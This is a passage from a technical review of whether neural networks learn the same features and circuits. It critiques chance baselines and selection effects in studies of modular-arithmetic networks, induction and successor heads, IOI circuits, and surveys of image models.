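| A neuron's input is constant on each coset | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it | True of almost all neurons |
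| Keeping the size of negative sums reduces the error | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it | True |

The last row refers to the networks' activation function, which sets negative sums to zero, making some of them indistinguishable from a true zero. When Stander and colleagues replaced it with the absolute value, the already tiny error fell further.

For the third row, they tried every subgroup (156 for five cards) and kept the one that fitted each neuron best. Choosing the best match can't explain the result. Their score is the sum of the variances within the cosets, divided by the total variance. Arbitrary values would score about 2 or more on every subgroup except the one-element subgroup and the whole group, which aren't informative. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below one millionth.

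They also tested their reading by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as the coset reading predicts. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm and got results in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the coset reading, although failing them could have refuted it. Few circuit studies include this kind of null baseline for an explanation.

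An untrained network is another useful baseline. Both groups followed their measures through training and saw the structure emerge. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) makes the comparison more systematically, with 200 untrained networks for each task.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

According to Wu and colleagues, both readings describe individual neurons correctly. One can picture the five cards as the corners of a regular figure in four dimensions. Each matrix in the standard representation rotates or reflects the figure, moving every corner to the position of a corner. If a neuron's input is the position of one corner along a fixed line, it is a combination of matrix entries, as in the first reading. It also depends only on where that corner goes, so it is constant on cosets, as in the second. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input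 has both properties exactly when it has this form.

Both readings had left out how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit of this kind has at least one neuron for every pair of corners, which means at least 25 for the standard representation. The other four-dimensional representation needs a figure with ten corners, and so at least 100 neurons. This would explain why the networks preferred the standard representation, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because both representations use matrices of the same size.

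To compare the explanations, they turned each one into a guarantee of accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised version.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead exceeds this limit. The real network must get these right.

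Vagueness can't help an explanation pass, because anything it leaves out raises the limit in step 3. All 100 networks trained on the card group were perfectly accurate. Under the coset reading, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was 0 per cent for every network. Under the new explanation, it averaged 50.4 per cent, with at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and 0 per cent for most of the others. Checking the new explanation took about a third of the time needed to try every input.

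A high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against one, because the calculation may have been needlessly pessimistic. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own treatment of the coset reading. They inspected the networks that had failed under the new explanation and found that many did depart from it, for instance because some pairs of corners had no neuron. Excluding these networks raises the average guarantee to 91.7 per cent, but leaves out 45 of the 100. For a claim of universality, the average across all 100 networks, 50.4 per cent, is the fairer figure. All the networks had both neuron-level properties, but only about half demonstrably had the same complete circuit.

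### The clock and the pizza

The apparent counterexample to universality mentioned earlier came from modular addition, an even simpler group task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. The networks often placed the numbers around a circle, or around several circles with a different order on each. They then seemed to use one of two algorithms.

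The clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 2 and 4, of 1 and 5, and of 7 and 11 all lie on the line through 3 and 9, and each pair adds up to 6 modulo 12. The line therefore gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the network combines several circles. For a circle with frequency w, the scores for a candidate answer c are:

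clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor provides a test, because only the pizza algorithm should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured how much that score depended on a − b, using a scale on which 1 means no dependence. The result was 0.85 for a network with ordinary attention (the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others) and 0.17 for a network with its attention fixed at a constant. When they gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

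The main charts in Zhong and colleagues' paper show only networks whose number embeddings lay on nearly perfect circles. These were 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues disclose this filter and also print unfiltered charts for the one-layer networks. The excluded networks may use related algorithms, but "clock or pizza" does not describe everything the training runs produced.

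### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the networks, each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order and narrows the answer to a group of neighbours on that circle. Only the right answer is in all of these groups.

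In networks of both kinds, they found that the input to almost every first-layer neuron was close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. Replacing these neurons with exact waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings. They also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did. The claim is therefore testable, but it describes only a general template. They write that an abstract algorithm "leaves room for different low-level implementations" and accept that clock and pizza circuits can be very different at that level.

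The template also does not fit networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every available frequency instead of a handful. When McCracken and colleagues extend the idea to rearrangements, they rely on the coset interpretation, which gave Wu and colleagues no guarantee.

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, the study that disputed the counterexample, goes further and concludes that the clock form does not arise in practice. It examines two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one of each kind. In both, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a flat disc, with more than 99 per cent of the variation in two dimensions. But a network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a ring). The study counts the disc and the torus as one class because flattening the torus gives the disc, although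 the two are topologically different.

### Choosing the level after seeing the result

Whether clock and pizza networks are the same depends on what one compares:

| Level | Do they agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes |
| Template | Yes |
| Shape of the first-layer inputs | Yes, though another architecture differs |
| How confidence depends on a − b | No |
| Frequencies used | Not reliably, even between seeds |

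A researcher who wants to rescue universality can move up this table, and one who wants to refute it can move down. Each row may be correct, but choosing the row after seeing the results is a selection effect, much like reporting only the best-matching pair of layers. McCracken and colleagues describe how this happened in their own work. They first expected networks to learn the exact theorem, with frequencies that divide the modulus. Networks often learned only one such frequency, so they loosened the definition until it covered the others too. That is a normal way to arrive at a hypothesis, but the observations that prompted the change can't also count as a test of it. (The prediction about the number of frequencies is better evidence.)

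*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network perfectly matches any algorithm if the mapping between their internal states can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, such mappings achieved over 80 per cent agreement even with untrained networks.

So researchers need to choose the level of comparison in advance and give an example of a network that would not count as a match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds such examples by training networks with 2 to 6 layers to carry out the same explicit program, and others to carry out different programs for the same task. A good criterion should match networks that share a program and reject pairs that solve the task with different programs.

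### Eighty-five circuits in one network

Fixing the level of explanation may not be enough, because a single network can have many valid explanations at the same level. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or" from two binary inputs. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to try every possible circuit.

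They first tried removing every combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A set of neurons counted only if interventions on it had exactly the effects the algorithm implied. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to neurons in the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

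The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had only one reading. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer readings, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

Two researchers may therefore report different circuits even if they study identical networks. Méloux and colleagues count 56 algorithms for "exclusive or" at the depth they considered. If a network is compatible with 20 of them and each researcher reports one of the 20 at random, they will report the same one only 5 per cent of the time. This rate is the within-model ceiling, and when it is so low, a mismatch between two different networks is very weak evidence that they work differently.

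A match can mean just as little. If a second network is compatible with an unrelated set of 20 of the 56 algorithms, the two lists will share about seven by chance, and the probability that they share none is about one in 100,000. A researcher who keeps looking for an algorithm that explains both networks will therefore almost certainly find one. A better test would be whether the complete lists share more than about seven algorithms.

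The large counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A stricter test, such as Wu and colleagues' guarantee, would reject many explanations that ignore part of the network. But choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two equally simple explanations that are swapped by a symmetry of the network, so the network provides no basis for choosing between them.

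The problem also seems to occur in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

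## Circuits in language models

Researchers can't try every input to a language model, and in large models they can rarely read a complete algorithm from the weights. They usually describe circuits in terms of attention heads. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, and each head determines which earlier tokens the current token uses information from and what that information is. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and larger models can have more than a thousand, so researchers looking for a head with a particular function have many candidates.

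### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a sequence that has already appeared. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", an induction head raises the prediction for "Lovelace". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- **Prefix matching:** at a token that has appeared before, the head attends to the token that came next last time.
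- **Copying:** the head raises the prediction for the token it attends to.

To score a head, Olsson and colleagues repeated a block of 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of attention that went to the right positions. A perfect head scores 1. Because the tokens are random, memorised word pairings cannot explain a high score. A separate copying score runs from −1 to 1.

In small models, researchers could also read the induction mechanism from the weights. It needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later one, the induction head, then attends to a token whose record matches the current token.

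Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, with one training run for each. Induction heads formed in all the models with more than one layer. They appeared abruptly, early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). This is how Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence that the heads cause the improvement:

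| Models | Heads contribute to in-context learning | Heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads, all in small models. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, so the fact that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved is weaker evidence of a link in those models.

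These grades concern what induction heads do for a model, not whether every model has them. For large models, the answer to the second question depends on the detection score.

### The best score without the mechanism

The largest model in the study has 40 layers of 40 heads, so its best induction head is the best of 1,600. Olsson and colleagues write that a clear subset of heads shows the two properties "with much greater than random chance", but they don't say what would be expected by chance.

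A head that spread its attention evenly over all the available tokens would have a prefix-matching score of about 0.03. If every head instead put all its attention on one random token at each step, the average score would be the same, and the best of 1,600 heads would score about 0.05 or 0.06 when scores are averaged over ten sequences. The three heads that Olsson and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, so multiple comparisons can't explain their scores.

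A head could still get a perfect prefix-matching score without doing induction. In a sequence that repeats every 25 tokens, the right place to attend is always 24 tokens back, so a head that always attended there would score perfectly without comparing any tokens. Such a head is unlikely, and varying the length of the repeated block would expose it.

The most useful baseline in the study is the one-layer model, which learns from the same text but can't combine heads from different layers. No induction heads formed in it. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture slightly, so that a head could select a token partly by the token before it. With this change, one-layer models did show the abrupt improvement in in-context learning. Few universality studies have a control that makes the mechanism impossible while changing so little else.

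The weakness of this baseline is that the one-layer models have only 12 heads, and the highest score among 12 heads is a lower bar than the highest among 1,600. A fairer baseline would be the highest score among all of a large model's heads just before the abrupt change. Olsson and colleagues plot scores over training for a sample of 100 heads from each large model but don't report that maximum.

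Later studies use other cut-offs, which give very different counts. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses prefix matching alone, and reports that about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, score 0.3 or more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be in the top 5 per cent for both prefix matching and copying, and finds seven. But any network with 1,024 heads, even an untrained one, has 51 in the top 5 per cent for each score. If the two scores were unrelated, about 2.6 heads would be in both groups by chance. This relative cut-off is fine for the paper's purpose, which was to check that another kind of head wasn't an induction head, but it couldn't show that a model has induction heads at all.

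A high score also doesn't guarantee that two models use the same circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head attends one position later. If so, GPT-2 and the small models perform the same function through different steps.

### Successor heads

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested heads on eight kinds of ordered sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raised the next item in the sequence more than any other item. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

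The head reported for each model is again the highest-scoring one from a large search, but chance is unlikely to explain its score. A head that ranked the items at random would get about one token right in each sequence, or about 8 of the 290 tokens that have a successor. That is 3 per cent, far below the required 50 per cent.

The threshold is also less demanding because about two thirds of the listed tokens are the numbers from 1 to 200, so a head that could only count would pass. Gould and colleagues report separate results for each kind of sequence, but only for the best heads of three models.

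Gould and colleagues also examined what the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B does on ordinary text. Passages where it supplied a successor accounted for 38 per cent of the head's total reduction in prediction error. It also had other functions, such as helping to complete acronyms. The name "successor head" therefore describes only part of what it does, and a head with the same name in another model could have quite different other functions. They claim only a "weak form of universality", which seems right.

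### A stable algorithm with changing parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens. They studied four simple tasks: choosing a pronoun of the right gender, making a verb agree with its subject, completing a range of years with a later year, and indirect object identification (IOI).

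In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model reads a prompt such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" and should predict "Ann". Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm that Pythia-160m uses for this task at the end of training. Induction heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from the subject, "Tom". Name-mover heads then attend to "Ann" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the predicted probability of the repeated name.

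The heads that filled these roles changed during training. One head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which helps with the years task, lost its function near the end of training just as a head in another layer took it over, and performance hardly changed.

To find out whether the IOI algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads in each role again at every checkpoint they tested and measured how much of the relevant effect disappeared when they removed those heads. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. These shares stayed stable through training and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

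This is good evidence that one network can keep an algorithm while its components change, but the percentages need a baseline. A head qualified for a role only if it scored above 10 per cent on a test for that role and removing it hurt performance. Removing all the heads chosen this way should therefore hurt performance a good deal. A useful baseline would be the percentage for an equal number of heads whose removal also hurts performance but which fail the test for the role.

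The evidence across networks is also narrower than the title suggests. The detailed comparison of algorithms covers one task and one family of models trained on the same data. Even within that family, Pythia-160m did not use the "duplicate-token" heads that the larger models used. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge both limits and think harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, might well give different results.

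### How many heads two circuits share by chance

A natural way to compare two circuits is to count the heads they have in common. Suppose that each of two circuits in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the 144 heads. If they were unrelated, each head of the first would have a 26/144 chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

26 × 26 / 144 ≈ 4.7 heads

An overlap of five heads is therefore no evidence of a connection. An overlap of nine or more would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

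Many studies report the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in either circuit. Here its chance level is 4.7 / 47.3, or 0.10. If each circuit contains a share p of all the parts, the chance level is about p / (2 − p), so it rises from 0.03 for circuits with 5 per cent of the parts to 0.33 for circuits with half of them. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size fluctuates during training and tends to be larger in larger models, so a raw Jaccard index may rise or fall just because the circuits have grown or shrunk.

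Even an expected overlap of 4.7 heads is too low if some heads could never have been chosen. If both circuits draw only on the later half of the network, the pool shrinks to 72 heads and the expected overlap doubles to 9.4. A few heads that matter for almost any text would raise it further. A better baseline is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, found with the same method in the same model.

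All of this applies only within one network or between checkpoints of the same training run. Head numbers are arbitrary across retrained models, because swapping heads 3 and 7 of a layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Two retrained models could therefore have identical circuits and still share only as many head positions as expected by chance.

A match across models therefore has to rest on what the heads do, which gives the analyst more freedom to decide how many roles there are, how to test for each and what score is enough. Suppose a circuit has five roles, and 2 per cent of heads pass the test for any one of them by chance. In a model with 144 heads, at least one head will pass a given test 95 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the model will have a candidate for all five roles about three times in four, even if it has no such circuit.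 A false match becomes much less likely if the heads must also affect the output, and do so through one another, or if the tests are fixed on one model before being applied to another.

### Retrained copies compared head by head

Comparing attention patterns directly avoids the need to name each head's role. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of many small architectures and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small, changing only the seed between copies. For each head, they recorded how much every token in a prompt attended to every earlier token. They then used cosine similarity to find the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy, and averaged the similarity scores of these best matches.

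In a typical model with eight layers, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Bali and colleagues conclude that heads in the middle layers are the least stable, which would be a problem for circuits that depend on them. Adding weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable. As with neurons, universality depends partly on the training method.

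Their score doesn't subtract the similarity of unrelated heads, which can be high. Suppose one head always attends to the first token of a prompt and another spreads its attention evenly. For a prompt of n tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n)

The similarity between the attention patterns of two heads that do quite different things is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.54 for 10 and 0.30 for 50. It is higher for short prompts because early tokens have few places to attend to, so the patterns can't differ much there. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to greater variation in how tokens interact, but a falling chance level would have the same effect.

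The dip in the middle layers has a similar problem. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer of the same model, and found that middle-layer heads were the most distinct from one another. Heads in early and late layers are more alike, so each will closely match some head in any retrained copy, whether or not it has a true counterpart there. Subtracting the similarity between different heads of the same layer might shrink the dip or remove it. The middle layers' score of 0.70 could even be the more impressive result, because their heads are so distinct.

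Public retrained models make such comparisons easier. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that help resolve ambiguous words, looks for these heads in nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints to check whether they arise at similar times and places.

### Random circuits of the same size

Before asking whether a circuit recurs, one should check that it is special in the network where someone found it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two were hard-coded into small networks, so the right answer was known. The others were an induction circuit, a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions, and the GPT-2 small circuits for IOI and for the years task. They treated a circuit as a set of edges, which are the connections between heads and layers. Three strict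 tests gave these results:

| Circuit | Performs like the whole model | Removing it leaves no trace of the ability | Has no unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded (both) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python documentation | No | No | Yes |
| IOI | No | No | No |
| Years | No | No | No |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the years circuit, without making either less faithful to the model. A study that compared these edge lists with another model's would partly be comparing edges that the circuits don't need.

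The circuits did much better against random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size, and drew 100 for each comparison. The IOI and years circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the whole model. A random circuit fails if it lacks any essential edge, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. If 30 edges are essential, a random 90 per cent of the model will include all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. The comparison still shows that the published circuits are not arbitrary subsets of the model.

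Removing circuits was a less reliable test. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But when removal meant substituting activations from a slightly altered prompt, removing the circuit for IOI or the years task also did more damage than removing the entire model. That result must reflect the substitution more than the circuit, and Shi and colleagues conclude that this test alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

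Random circuits can also be too weak a baseline, since most edges do nothing for a given task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, uses a stricter one. Removing the 20 top-ranked edges in GPT-2 lowered faithfulness to 0.014. The researchers then drew 100 sets of 20 edges from those ranked 21st to 200th, and removing even the most damaging set left faithfulness at 0.758. The top-ranked edges therefore mattered far more than those ranked just below them. Using the most damaging of 100 sets also makes some allowance for the top edges having been selected by a search.

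Neither comparison tests whether the search would find a convincing circuit in any network. To test this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with randomised weights, and names the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing practice. Claims of universality need both kinds of comparison, because a circuit can outperform every random circuit in its own network and still owe its form to the search method.

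### Different circuits from the same network

The within-model ceiling for circuits is the agreement between two searches of the same network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how far this agreement falls short of perfect. They searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for circuits behind IOI, subject–verb agreement and the years task, repeating each search in full on 100 resamples of the prompts. They also paraphrased prompts where possible and varied how they removed edges and averaged their effects.

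Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. The fast approximations that most searches use are only part of the cause. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of every edge exactly for IOI in GPT-2 small, each edge's effect still varied greatly from prompt to prompt. A search averages these effects and keeps only the edges above some cut-off, so a small shift in the averages can add or remove many edges. This adds to the problem of non-unique explanations seen in small networks.

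Some of the variation may be real, because a single task can involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In some pairs, neither circuit could account for the model's behaviour on the other variant. For IOI, this happened in all three models tested.

Edge overlap was a poor predictor of which circuits would transfer. Among the top 5 per cent of edges, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Both medians are far above the 0.03 expected for random edges, so a researcher who compared overlap only with chance would have called the circuits similar even in pairs that didn't transfer.

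Circuit searches can give stable results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0 between circuits found with three different seeds and different subsets of the data. The seeds affected only the search, so this result sets a high ceiling for circuit overlap on one task but isn't evidence about retrained models.

These ceilings affect how to interpret the results on training. Tigges and colleagues found that the parts of a circuit can shift considerably between checkpoints, even late in training. They used only 70 prompts for IOI, so some of the shift could come from the circuit search rather than the network. Repeating the search on a single checkpoint with resampled prompts would show how much. The changes of role are more secure because the researchers scored the heads' behaviour directly, so the finding that the layer 4 head stopped acting as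 a name mover doesn't depend on a circuit search.

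## Surveys of many pretrained models, and how many independent samples they hold

Researchers can't tell how widely a feature recurs by comparing two networks, or even ten retrained copies of one. They need many different networks, and the cheapest way to get them is to use trained models that other people have published. In a survey of these models, researchers can score every dimension they extract instead of a few hand-picked ones, which removes one selection effect. But published models are often related, so a large survey may contain much less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

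### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Mahner and colleagues surveyed 162 image models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 of other designs. They ran every model on the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the last layer before the output. They then scored the models as follows:

1. For each model, compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of photographs.
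2. Find 50 dimensions that together reproduce these similarities as well as possible. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more.
3. Match the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of another, maximising the total squared cosine.
4. Correct for chance with 1,000 shuffles of the photographs, using the 95 per cent threshold and the rescaling described earlier, with a separate threshold for each dimension.
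5. Average the result over the other 161 models.

The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54 and averaged 0.196. A dimension for food scored 0.30, and one for round, dial-like objects scored 0.15. The within-model ceiling (median 0.84) varied from 0.23 to 0.995 between dimensions, so a second decomposition of the same model barely reproduced some of them. Dividing each dimension's score by its own ceiling would help distinguish these unstable dimensions from those that are actually specific to one model.

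The survey also measures the streetlight effect well. Human raters looked at the photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They could not find a property that the photographs shared for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Anyone who picks dimensions because they are easy to recognise will therefore pick mostly those that recur across models. Yet the universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's similarities than the others (the median correlation within models was 0.08), so a catalogue of them would leave out much of what each model represents.

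### Untrained networks that agree with one another

Mahner and colleagues ran the same procedure on random noise, on the main components of the raw pixels, and on untrained versions of 79 architectures:

| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random noise with the surveyed models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels with the surveyed models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks with the surveyed models | 0.047 |
| Surveyed models with one another | 0.196 |
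| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |

(Noise scores slightly above zero because about 5 per cent of its matches beat the threshold by chance, and the rest count as zero instead of as negative numbers.)

A researcher who used the 0.047 as the baseline could reasonably conclude that most of the agreement between trained models depends on training, while one who used the 0.223 could reasonably conclude that training doesn't increase agreement at all. The conclusions differ because the baselines answer different questions. The first compares trained networks with untrained ones to test whether the particular dimensions that trained networks share exist before training, and they mostly don't. The second compares untrained networks with one another to test whether the amount of agreement between trained networks is unusual, and it isn't. Training seems to replace one set of shared dimensions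 with another.

The comparison between trained and untrained networks matters more because the universality hypothesis is about what training produces. But the 0.223 shows that this much agreement does not prove that networks have learned something about the world, since seventy-nine networks that had learned nothing agreed slightly more. Studies should report both baselines, but most studies of untrained language models do not.

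Similarity to brains and people doesn't always depend on training either. Among the surveyed models, those with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three photographs people would call the odd one out (0.76). Among untrained networks, the correlation was 0.06 for the neurons but 0.67 for the human choices. However, untrained networks predicted those choices only slightly better than chance (35 per cent against 33).

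Agreement was higher in earlier layers, averaging 0.377 a tenth of the way through the models. This is not necessarily better evidence for universality, because the untrained baseline comes from the last layer before the output. Untrained networks might agree even more in early layers, which are closer to the photographs.

### A shared visual diet

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, compared sets of networks, varying one thing at a time: 20 that differed only in their seed, 19 with different architectures, nine trained on different tasks, and 20 untrained ones. They split each layer's activations into perpendicular directions of greatest spread, more than 200,000 in all, and tried to predict each direction from a weighted sum of another network's activations. They fitted the weights on some photographs and tested them on others, so a flexible fit can't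 inflate the score by itself.

In every trained set, most directions scored near 0 and a few scored near 1. This pattern was much the same in the sets with different architectures and tasks as in the set with different seeds. Untrained networks also shared some directions, but these mostly tracked coarse patterns of brightness. The 100 most universal directions of the trained networks grouped photographs partly by the meaning of their captions (a correlation of 0.35), whereas those of the untrained networks did not (0.03). This fits the idea that training replaces the directions that untrained networks share.

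Chen and Bonner counted every direction equally, including those that account for almost none of a layer's variation. This makes their finding that most directions are unique to one network less secure than their finding that some are shared. The directions with the most variation were typically the most universal, so weighting each direction by its share of the variation would show more sharing between networks, though neither method is the only correct one.

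All 19 architectures had learned to classify ImageNet, and all nine tasks used its photographs. Chen and Bonner acknowledge this "shared visual diet". As a first check, they compared four networks trained on different kinds of image, including one trained on faces, and still found some strongly shared directions. Mahner and colleagues scored four such networks against their survey. The one trained only on faces averaged 0.056, and those trained on varied objects averaged 0.102 to 0.106. Training on different images may therefore remove much of the agreement, but evidently not all of it.

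Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, extend this concern into a general argument against strong universality, the view that all capable systems approach one best representation of the world. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and act on. They argue that networks agree where their constraints overlap, and that researchers have compared networks with very similar constraints, because people took the photographs, named the categories, and designed the architectures with human vision in mind. The agreement might therefore be specific to one cluster of human-centred models.

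Much of Bosch and colleagues' evidence comes from animals. Mantis shrimp, for example, have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. This counts against the idea that everything that sees will converge, but it is hardly relevant to whether two image classifiers will. The objection to the sampling is much stronger and doesn't depend on the animal evidence. Mahner and colleagues accept it as a limitation of their own survey. Bosch and colleagues don't deny that all systems may share some representations, so the dispute is about what a broader sample would show.

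The survey includes 25 networks that share one architecture and one set of training images (the Taskonomy collection) but were each trained on a different task. Average scores for groups of tasks ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole survey, and networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. This is roughly what Bosch and colleagues would predict, but with only one network per task, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two tasks is due to the seed. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* acknowledges this problem in its own use of the same networks, and relies on having several tasks in each group as a partial control.

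Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, such as architecture or training data, accounts for universality, but some of their tests were too small to support this. Among ten networks that learned without labels, those trained to tell images apart scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the others. This is a very large gap, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Ten networks are too few to conclude from this that the training method doesn't matter, which is a reason to train more.

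### When the majority defines what is universal

A universality score also depends on which models are in the survey. Suppose a survey has 100 models of one kind and 62 of another. Models of the same kind agree at 0.4, and models of different kinds don't agree at all. A model's average agreement with all the others will be about 0.25 in the larger group and 0.15 in the smaller. The larger group looks more universal only because it has more members.

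At least 64 of the 162 models learned to classify ImageNet, so a dimension useful for that task has many potential matches in other models. Mahner and colleagues recalculated the ranking of models using random subsets of 32 models and found that it was stable (a correlation of 0.97). But a random subset usually has about the same mix of models as the full survey, so this check can't detect a bias caused by the mix.

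### Pairs are not observations

A survey of 162 models has 162 × 161 / 2 = 13,041 pairs, but these aren't independent observations, because each model appears in 161 of them. One badly trained model would lower 161 scores at once. Even if the models were unrelated, the survey would contain only 162 independent samples.

The models aren't unrelated, either. If n observations have the same variance and every two of them have a correlation of r, their average is as uncertain as the average of

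n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

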